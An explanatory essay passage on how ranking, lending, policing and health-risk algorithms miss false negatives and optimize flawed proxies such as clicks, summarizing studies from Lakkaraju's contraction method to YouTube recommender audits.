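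Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to know whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges, even when the judges knew things that were missing from the data. Their method, called contraction, starts with a lenient judge. Suppose this judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return. A stricter judge, who sees similar defendants, releases 70 of 100, and 10 fail to return. The algorithm would pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 releases, and the researchers would count those 20 as detained. If 12 of them had failed to return, six failures would remain among 70 releases, four fewer than the stricter judge had at the same release rate. The comparison would use only observed outcomes.

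Contraction can only test policies stricter than the lenient judge's, which it does by removing people from the released group. It cannot test a more lenient policy because nobody knows what the ten detained defendants would have done if released. It can therefore find people whom judges released by mistake, but not people whom every judge detained by mistake.

The same numbers do limit how large the hidden error can be. Of the lenient judge's 100 defendants, 72 returned, 18 did not, and the outcomes of the other ten are unknown, so between 72% and 82% would have returned if all had been released. Chen, Li and Mao develop more general limits for training a model rather than just testing one. They also show when an exact answer is possible, but consider the required assumptions overly strong. Platforms that run two rankers on similar groups of users could make similar comparisons, although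 they would still have no data on items that both rankers omit.

Agreement between decision-makers can be useful too. De-Arteaga and colleagues reason that experts are probably right when they almost always reject a certain kind of case. Their method first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are known for every case. Where the predicted chance of acceptance is below 5%, it treats the experts' rejection as the true outcome. It then applies inverse propensity weighting to the remaining cases, all of which had a reasonable chance of acceptance.

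They tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and for those the data showed whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. The added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the workers rarely rejected calls predictably enough for the method to add many labels. The method helped a great deal on partly artificial data, but the researchers had built those data so that confident rejections were always correct.

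The method is much more careful than marking every rejected case as negative, but it cannot distinguish expertise from shared prejudice, a problem De-Arteaga and colleagues left to later work. It is also less convincing for ranking. Call workers bring their own training and experience to a case, whereas several rankers trained on the same log may all reject an item because the log has no data about it.

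### Why low estimates last

More data usually corrects a mistaken estimate, but a system that always acts on its current best estimate collects data only about the options it favors. Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, and it lends to any group it expects to repay at a higher rate.

| True repayment rate | Lender's estimate | Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | Lend | Defaults pull the estimate down until lending stops |
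| 90% | 70% | Refuse | No new data arrive, and the estimate stays at 70% |

The lender loses money when it lends to people who don't repay, so it discovers that mistake. It never discovers that it has turned away people who would have repaid, and it can make this mistake without any prejudice. If it makes five trial loans to a group that repays 90% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that two or more borrowers will default. Its estimate of the group's repayment rate then falls to 60% or lower, and it stops lending to the group, so it never gets the data that would correct the estimate.

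Running that risk may even be sensible. Wei worked out the best policy for a lender that has one group of applicants it can't tell apart and values money now more than money later. The lender should be lenient at first, since early loans also provide information, and become stricter as it learns more. If the results are bad enough, it should stop lending for good, even though it may be wrong about the group. By contrast, a lender that cares only about its average return over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of lending. Accepting some permanent false negatives is therefore reasonable from an impatient lender's point of view, but not from that of the applicants it refuses.

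A bank can refuse every loan applicant, but a feed has to show something, which helps a ranking system correct some of its mistakes. When a shown item disappoints and its score falls, the next item on the list takes its place, and its clicks may show that the system had underrated it. This process stops once the shown items actually perform better than the system's estimates for everything else, so it surfaces good items that were slightly underrated but not badly underrated ones. For example, if A gets clicks from 50% of the people who see it and the system estimates B's rate at 40%, B stays hidden even if its true rate is 60%.

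Repeated retraining does not solve the problem. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay and nine in ten belong to the more common of two types. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, and raising it above zero increases the rarer type's score and lowers the common type's. With full information, the best setting is zero, which puts both types at the cutoff and accepts everyone. If the lender starts with any higher number, it accepts only the rarer type. Those applicants all repay, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The lender's records show no defaults, but it keeps refusing the 90% of applicants who belong to the common type.

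Few real models are that rigid, so the example proves only that retraining can fail completely. It also shows how misleading a perfect record can be, since this lender's precision is 100% but its recall is 10%.

### Police patrols and reports from outside

The system in the lending example stops collecting data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that keeps collecting data everywhere for a while and still goes wrong. Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send officers. The officers record crimes where they patrol, and those records become new training data.

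The researchers model this as an urn containing balls of two colors, one for each neighborhood. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color. When both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, this is preferential attachment between two competitors. The long-run split between the colors depends on the starting balls and chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely, so the department may come to believe that one of two identical neighborhoods has nearly all the crime.

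Unequal crime rates make the outcome more extreme. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to neighborhood A and 11% of visits to neighborhood B. If B has a share *s* of the balls, its share of newly added balls will on average be

11s / (11s + 10(1 − s))

When B has half the balls, it gets 52.4% of the new ones, and when it has 60%, it gets 62.3%. Its share of new balls always exceeds its share of existing ones, so it eventually gets all the patrols, although it has barely more than half the crime. Here the system correctly identifies the neighborhood with more crime, because random draws keep sending the officer to both for long enough, but it greatly exaggerates the difference.

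The team repeated the exercise with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two regions with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation its share rose to 100%.

Police also learn about crimes from residents, whose calls do not depend on where officers are. This is the strongest practical objection to the idea that a system collects data only where it looks, and the urn model largely supports it. If reports and police discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the first region's long-run share at about 60%, fairly close to the correct 56.7%. The feedback was harder to control in their simulations of PredPol, a widely used commercial system. Its predictions varied greatly between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many residents' reports. Discarding more of the discovered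 incidents from heavily patrolled areas, which works much like inverse propensity weighting, brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the correct shares.

These results assume that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. If they don't, the outside evidence is itself biased, and the correction may fail.

The 30-day events in the ECG study were also outside evidence, since patients had them whether or not a doctor had ordered a test. Ranking systems also receive some outside evidence, such as when people search for a song they heard at a party or follow a friend's link to a video that their feed never showed them. This evidence should help most with items that are already popular elsewhere. A missed heart attack often brings the patient back to the hospital, but someone who never comes across a song she would have loved usually does nothing that a company could record.

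### When exposure changes what people like

So far, the user's tastes have stayed fixed while the system tried to learn them, but *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets them change. In its model, a number represents the user's interest in each item, and it can rise or fall every time the system shows that item. The paper calls the user's interests weakly degenerate if, for any given distance, they keep moving farther than that from where they started, even if they sometimes come back. Interests are strongly degenerate if, for any given distance, they eventually stay beyond it.

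For weak degeneracy in an item that the system shows over and over, it is enough, apart from a technical condition, that interest above some level always has a chance of rising further and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further. For strong degeneracy, each change must also be limited in size, and very high interest must keep rising, and very low interest keep falling, by at least some fixed amount on average.

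The team then simulated a user choosing from 100 items, five at a time, for 5,000 rounds. Clicking an item moved her interest in it slightly one way, and ignoring it moved her interest the other way. Every system except one that picked items at random soon narrowed its choices to about five items. The random system also changed her interests most slowly. Better predictions made the narrowing worse, and a system with perfect knowledge of her current interests changed them faster than two that had to learn from her clicks.

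Adding a little random noise to the perfect predictor sped up the drift, because it helped the system find by chance the items whose appeal grew fastest. Adding more noise slowed the drift, but a steady supply of new items worked better. When the number of items grew in proportion to time, the random system and both learning systems stopped pushing interests to extremes, but the perfect predictor continued. That is mildly reassuring for news feeds and video sites, which constantly receive new material, and less so for a shop with a fixed catalog.

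Jiang and colleagues built this drift into their simulated user, so the experiment cannot show how common it is among real people. They also assumed that a user's interest in each item is independent of interest in the others, and acknowledged that nobody can observe interests directly. But if tastes respond to exposure, even a site that tested every item once would miss some false negatives. A user might be indifferent to an unfamiliar kind of music at first but love it after hearing it ten times.

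## The case that clicks measure the wrong thing

Critics of ranking by engagement think a site would rank items badly even if it could show every item to every user and record who clicked on what, with position bias removed.

In the two-item example, correcting for position moves B to the top, although only a third of the people who click on it are glad they did. Suppose the figure for A is 80%, slightly lower than before.

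| Order on the page | Clicks per visitor | Glad visitors | Regretted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| B first, A second | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The new order gets more clicks, but a third fewer visitors end up glad, and people regret more than twice as many clicks. An engineer who compared the two orders by counting real users' clicks would therefore choose the worse one.

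What the site ought to compare is

P(click, once seen) × P(glad, once clicked)

which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20 for B. B would deserve the top slot only if more than two-thirds of the people who clicked on it were glad. Click data can give a very precise estimate of the left-hand factor, but no amount of it will reveal the other one.

### Wanting to stop and carrying on

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people would regret some of their clicks even if no company put revenue ahead of its users. They compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

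Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the current item, and if it likes the item, the user automatically goes on to the next one. If not, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how the session is likely to go. The model treats what the reflective self wants as the person's real preferences.

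Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, a quality the paper calls "moreishness".

On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she stays until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her *W*. So

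items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The platform can count the items she views but cannot observe their value to her. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five items. The table shows what happens under these settings as content becomes more moreish.

| Chance that an item hooks her (*p*) | Items viewed | Value to her |
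|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (*p*) changes, a user's sessions are longest at the point where visiting is worth nothing to her. The platform's figures keep improving up to that point, but if *p* rises slightly further, she quits altogether. This may be why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

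Good content can produce the same figures. If *p* stays at zero and *q* rises to 0.9, the user wants ten items, views ten and gets a value of 20. If *q* stays at 0.8 and *p* rises to about 0.83, she also views ten items but gets a value of only 5. A platform that looks only at session length cannot tell these two cases apart.

Moreish content can be good for users, because what hooks people is often also enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises from 3 toward 4 as *p* rises from 0 toward 1. The value to the user then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when *p* is about 0.55. It falls to zero when *p* is about 0.94, where sessions are longest. A platform that starts with dull content and maximizes engagement would therefore help its users for a while before harming them.

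Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement is nearly as good as maximizing value. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.05 and *v* is always within 0.1 of 3, a user whose best session is five items long loses at most about 1.2 out of roughly 10.

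Offering people a choice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If each recommended video has a 10% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, a menu of five has a 41% chance of containing at least one that does. The researchers found that maximizing engagement tended to make menus longer than was best for users, although they also constructed a case where it made the menu too short.

The model assumes that users know what to expect from a visit and stay away when they expect it to leave them worse off. The platform can therefore waste nearly all the value of a visit but can't make users worse off on average. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users whose opinions shift in response to what they click on, and its results suggest that less careful users can end up worse off. The platform gained most from users who followed a fixed clicking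 rule, and those users ended up with negative utility when its recommendations were far from their original opinions. Users who adapted by clicking less mostly did better.

The two papers show that engagement and satisfaction could diverge badly without anyone noticing. Neither measures how moreish real content is, so they don't show that this happens in practice.

### What selection does to a good measure

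Clicks may track satisfaction fairly well across ordinary items and still be a poor way to choose the best ones. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and all of them apply to clicks.

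For ranking, the least worrying of the four forms of Goodhart's law is the regressional one. If clicks reflect value plus some luck, the most-clicked items will tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose value and luck both follow bell curves with the same spread. An item whose click score is ten points above average will then typically be only five points above average in value. It is still likely to be better than an item with a lower score, so the site shouldn't change its ranking. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law wasn't really about this effect.

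Extremal failures are more serious. In these, the relationship between the measure and the goal holds in the ordinary range but changes at the top. Among honest headlines, for example, a higher click rate may well mean a more interesting article. But the highest click rates may belong to headlines that promise something the article doesn't contain, and a ranker that learned from ordinary headlines would put those first.

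In a causal failure, someone changes the measure directly without improving what it was meant to measure. Autoplay, for example, can increase watch time without making any video better. Position bias is similar, because ranking an item higher can bring it more clicks without making it better. Correcting for position bias leaves the other distortions in place.

Adversarial failures involve other people with their own goals. Once publishers know that clicks bring exposure, they have a reason to write more misleading headlines. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. Even if clicks were a good measure of satisfaction when a company adopted them, they may become a worse one because the company uses them.

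The harm from optimizing for clicks depends partly on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often that gap is extremely large. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the gap isn't independent of the goal. Clickbait may be such a case, because the items that attract the most undeserved clicks may also be among the least valuable.

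Suppose ten of a site's 1,000 items have misleading headlines that get them more clicks than any of the others. If the site removes the less-clicked half, only 2% of the remaining items are misleading. If it shows just the ten most-clicked items, all ten are misleading. Ranking systems choose a handful of items from millions, so even a rare kind of error can fill the page.

### When the measure leaves something out

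Many platforms now combine several signals, as X does with its 15 predicted actions. This should help if the signals cover everything people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when the signals leave something out.

One example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers tell the system to maximize revenue and quality.

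Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximizes | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured total rises throughout, while overall value rises to 20 and then falls below where it started. Designers who check early will find that the proxy works.

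The paper's main theorem generalizes this result. It makes the following assumptions:

- People's utility depends on several attributes and increases with each of them.
- A constraint on resources also increases with each attribute, so getting more of one eventually means giving up some of another.
- The proxy increases with the attributes it includes but leaves out at least one.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.
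- For any level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

Under these assumptions, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy will eventually bring utility down to or below any given level, however low. This holds for every proxy of this kind and every way of maximizing it. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

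The theorem's result depends heavily on the condition about how far an omitted attribute can fall. In the recommender example, the loss stops at 14.1, because reducing diversity below zero would use up space instead of freeing it. A real feed may be closer to the example or to the theorem, depending on how bad the omitted attributes can get. A feed can hardly have less than no diversity, but a community's well-being can probably get much worse than neutral.

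The theorem also concerns where optimization ends up, and companies can stop or change course before then. At the start of the example, a little more revenue is worth much more than the diversity it displaces, so maximizing revenue and quality is the right choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that designers can keep improving the outcome if they regularly switch the proxy to whichever attributes are most worth increasing, provided that the system moves slowly and doesn't waste resources. But designers would need some way of assessing diversity and well-being to notice when the feed passed the middle row of the table.

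Later theory suggests that a proxy may fail even if it includes every attribute people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and finds conditions under which such a proxy can still be catastrophic, for instance because the state it rates highest is the one people would rate lowest. This proves that such proxies can exist, but gives little indication of how likely an engineer is to choose one.

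*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the mistake of rewarding a step toward a goal as if it were valuable in itself. This mistake seems easy to make with clicks, because people usually click to get something else, such as an answer or a good film. The paper proves that even a small reward of this kind can lead to severe misalignment. In its main example, staying at the intermediate step earns on average a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. But after reaching the goal, the system must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it earns more by staying at the intermediate step and never reaching the goal.

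Search is similar, because someone who finds the answer stops searching. If a search engine earned credit for every click, it could score higher with results that were always nearly right than with results that answered the question.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

A well-measured failure of a proxy comes from medicine. Many American health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments, and use software to find the patients who need it most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Science News' *Bias in a common health care algorithm disproportionately hurts black patients* identifies the product as Optum's Impact Pro.

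The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost was a sensible proxy for illness, since sick people generally need more care and insurance records contain everyone's costs. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

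The researchers had the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outside researchers rarely have both a proxy and such good evidence about what the proxy is meant to measure.

The software's cost predictions were close to unbiased. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest that this is because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care and because doctors may have treated them differently. More accurate cost predictions would reproduce that difference more closely.

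Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of illness, since a patient has to see a doctor to get one. The team therefore looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function, so the gap didn't come only from the way doctors recorded diagnoses.

To estimate how many people the bias affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The Black share of patients the software automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no software could have known in advance.

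For a fairer test, the researchers trained three new models to predict different things, using the same method and the same kinds of data, excluding race. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
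| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. It also captured more of the illness in the whole population, but less of the cost. All three models looked reasonable by ordinary measures of accuracy, so a company comparing them only on predicted cost would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the one it already used.

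Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the patients, inputs and training method unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

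This is very strong evidence that a proxy can look accurate and still fail many people, and that a better target can fix much of the problem. It is less direct evidence about clicks, since nobody has a laboratory test for whether a person was glad to see a post. But it suggests that clicks could be a good guide to satisfaction on average and still badly undervalue particular kinds of items or the tastes of particular groups, and that better click prediction would not reveal this.

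### How the two failures compound

In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the user clicked every shown item that pleased her and no others. Suppose instead that she also clicks out of curiosity on 25 of the 40 shown items that don't please her. The log now records 85 successes out of 100 shown items, although only 60 of those items were good. The 40 good items the system never showed are still missing from the log.

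Each failure makes the other harder to notice. An apparent success rate of 85% gives engineers less reason to look for better items elsewhere. The 25 false successes also take up places that could have gone to missed items. When the engineers retrain the model, it learns to select more items like those 25, so more of the page may go to things that make people curious without pleasing them.

Fixing only one failure may not help much. Suppose the site learns which of the shown items pleased the user but nothing about the unshown ones. It can keep the 60 good items and replace the other 40 with unshown items chosen at random. Only about two of the replacements will be good, because only 40 of the 900 unshown items are good.

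Suppose the site tests every item but still counts clicks. It finds the 40 missing items, but if one in ten of the 860 unwanted items also gets a click out of curiosity, it adds 86 false successes. Of the 211 items that now have clicks, 100 are good. If the site can't tell which ones and fills its 100 places at random from the 211, it will show about 47 good items, fewer than when it started.

| What the site fixes | Good items among the 100 shown |
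|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Only the measure | About 62 |
| Only the missing evidence | About 47 |
| Both | 100 |

The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the result depends on it. If curious clicks were rare enough among the unshown items, testing everything would be an improvement even without a better measure. The shown items already include 25 false successes, and the site would break even if testing added about 42 more, or roughly one in twenty of the unwanted items it had never shown.

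### The reply from those who trust behavior

Defenders of behavioral data can accept that people regret some of their clicks and still doubt that anything else is a better guide, because what people say they want is often aspirational. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, who are themselves critics of engagement, give an example in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024). When Netflix still rented DVDs by mail, one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later.

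In the model, every item has some enrichment, meaning its real value to the user, and some temptation. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and their options include things they could do away from the platform. A user might, for example, give enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
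| Serious documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Good thriller | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Game on her phone | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, which she would rate highest, she plays the game instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the thriller, she watches it and gets 6. She is therefore worse off when the platform follows her stated wants than when it accounts for what she will actually choose. But if the platform adds the clip to the list, she watches that instead and gets only 2. The author who returned *Lawrence of Arabia* eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, with few alternatives.

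Anwar and colleagues prove that if a platform knew all these values and how often each outside option was available, it should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user might do instead. The platform would need behavioral data to work that out, so they are arguing against relying on behavior alone. They note that their argument applies better to services where people pick something to watch than to social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

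Survey answers are also scarce, which is another reason to keep using behavior. Christakopoulou and colleagues report a 2% response rate, and a site with millions of items could not rank them all from so few answers. Ratings may also be an imperfect measure of a person's considered wants. Anwar and colleagues allow temptation to influence ratings and assume only that it influences them less than it influences choices.

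There is also some direct evidence that rankings based on behavior can help people, even if behavior is an imperfect measure of satisfaction. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that consumers benefited substantially more from personalized rankings than from a single list of bestsellers shown to everyone. The gains were uneven, and the comparison doesn't show how much better a ranking based on satisfaction might have been.

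The best argument for trusting behavior is that people keep returning to services they could leave. The model of impulsive and reflective selves partly supports this, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) draws a similar distinction. In its model, a user's decision to engage is informative, but what she then consumes reveals nothing about what kind of user she is, because she didn't choose it deliberately.

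But a return visit only shows that someone expects the service to be at least as good as the alternatives. In the table of session lengths, the user whose sessions last 14 items keeps coming back even though she gets a value of 1, when less moreish content would have given her 10. Some visits aren't deliberate, as when a friend sends a link and the video starts playing inside a chat.

A platform can learn more by looking at visits and session lengths together. When sessions get longer, the content has probably improved if more people are also visiting, but it has probably become harder to stop consuming if fewer are. A company that looked only at session length would count both changes as progress.

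## The case that rankings mostly pass on what people already want

Sceptics think critics blame ranking systems for too much. Attention was uneven long before anyone trained software on clicks. When Merton described in 1968 how famous scientists crowd out unknown ones, readers were choosing papers from printed journals.

Counting clicks on recommendations can also exaggerate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves, sees a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Simply counting clicks would attribute this one to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates based on such counts were that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue. The true effect is the difference between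 what people did and what they would have done without the recommendations. The sceptics' best evidence comes from attempts to estimate this difference.

### Search engines and popular pages

In the early 2000s, some researchers worried that search engines would entrench sites that were already popular, an effect called "googlearchy". Someone writing a new web page would search for related pages, find a popular one near the top and link to it. That link would raise the popular page's rank, so more people would find it. In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) calculated how strong this loop should be and compared the result with real traffic.

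The baseline is a web without search engines, where people follow links at random. A page's traffic *t* is then roughly proportional to *k*, the number of links pointing to it. Google's PageRank score, *p*, estimates the chance that a random surfer will visit the page next, so on average it is also proportional to *k*.

A search engine adds two steps. It sorts pages by importance, and people then click mostly on the top results. The researchers assumed that PageRank alone determines a page's average rank *r*, with 1 at the top. In a large crawl of the web from 2003, they found that

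r ∝ p^(−1.1)

They then used seven million queries to AltaVista, an early search engine, to measure how quickly clicks fall with rank:

t ∝ r^(−1.6)

Putting the first formula into the second, and using the fact that *p* is proportional to *k*, gives

t ∝ p^(1.1 × 1.6) ≈ k^1.8

Cho and Roy's earlier estimates implied an even higher exponent, 2.25. Any exponent above 1 widens the popular page's advantage. If one page has ten times as many links as another and gets 63 times the traffic, and new links arrive in proportion to traffic, it will soon have more than ten times as many links.

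To test the prediction, the team collected data on 28,164 sites. They chose 26,124 with Yahoo's random page service and 2,040 from the sites with the most traffic. Link counts came from Yahoo and traffic figures from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. No single exponent fitted all the data, but over part of the range traffic grew as the number of links raised to a power of about 0.8.

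| | Exponent | Traffic from ten times as many links |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without search engines | 1 | 10 times |
| Prediction with search engines | 1.8 | 63 times |
| Observed | About 0.8 | About 6 times |

Popular sites therefore got less extra traffic than either model predicted. With an exponent below 1, a popular page still gains more links than an obscure one, but its relative lead shrinks.

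Fortunato and colleagues traced the error to an assumption that every search ranks the whole web. If a list contained a million pages, the formula would give the first page about four billion times as many clicks as the last. But a real query returns only the pages that match it. If the same two pages are first and last in a list of ten, the first gets only about 40 times as many clicks. An obscure page can also come first when no famous page matches the query.

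This effect can be large. If every page has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a query, a typical list of results includes only about one of the web's 1,000 most important pages, at or near the top. All 1,000 therefore get roughly equal traffic from search. The researchers measured how many results 200,000 real queries returned, then simulated 4.5 million searches with the same mix of broad and narrow queries. The simulated traffic matched the observed pattern over four orders of magnitude.

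That is a good fit for such a simple model, but the traffic data include visits from links, bookmarks and emails as well as searches. The study also compares different sites at one time instead of following the same sites as they gained links. An earlier version, *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006), argued that search engines actively favor less popular pages. The later claim that searching for specific topics weakens the popularity loop is easier to defend.

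A feed has no search query to limit which items compete. Personalization can limit them in a similar way, because a jazz fan and a football fan get different candidates, but the software infers their interests partly from their responses to earlier recommendations. For feeds, sceptics therefore need evidence that people's choices come mostly from something other than the recommendations.

### Subscriptions and links on YouTube

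YouTube became the main test case because critics said its recommendations drew ordinary viewers into "rabbit holes" of extremist videos. The company says recommendations account for 70% of viewing time, so they could have this effect. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recruited 1,181 Americans who, between July and December 2020, installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them.

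The team used lists from other researchers and watchdog groups to classify 322 channels as "alternative", including Joe Rogan's, and 290 as extremist. Only 15% of participants watched any alternative video and 6% any extremist one, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 92.9% of alternative views and 84.7% of extremist views. People who had expressed more hostile sexism in a 2018 survey also spent more time on both types of video.

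About half the views of these videos came directly after the viewer visited a page outside YouTube, such as another social network. The figure for mainstream news videos was 41.7%, which weakens the evidence of special demand for these videos.

The researchers then counted rabbit holes, using four conditions that each narrowed the definition further.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
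|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that YouTube was routinely radicalizing its viewers in 2020. Still, 3% of participants in less than half a year would be a lot of people across the whole platform, and the extension missed anything they watched on their phones. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of such videos. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some subscribers may have discovered these channels through the older system.

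### Bots that copy real viewers

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) examines what the recommender adds to a viewer's own choices, using automated accounts that copied real people. The study took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos.

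For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. Each video had a score for how partisan its channel was, and the researchers defined

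user's preference = partisanship of the real viewing − partisanship of the bot's viewing

The average difference was positive for all three rules, which means that the recommendations were, on average, less partisan than the videos people chose for themselves. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for those who watched the most far-right content.

A second experiment tested how quickly recommendations adapt when someone's tastes change. After watching 30 far-right videos, a bot switched to watching the videos in a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on its homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

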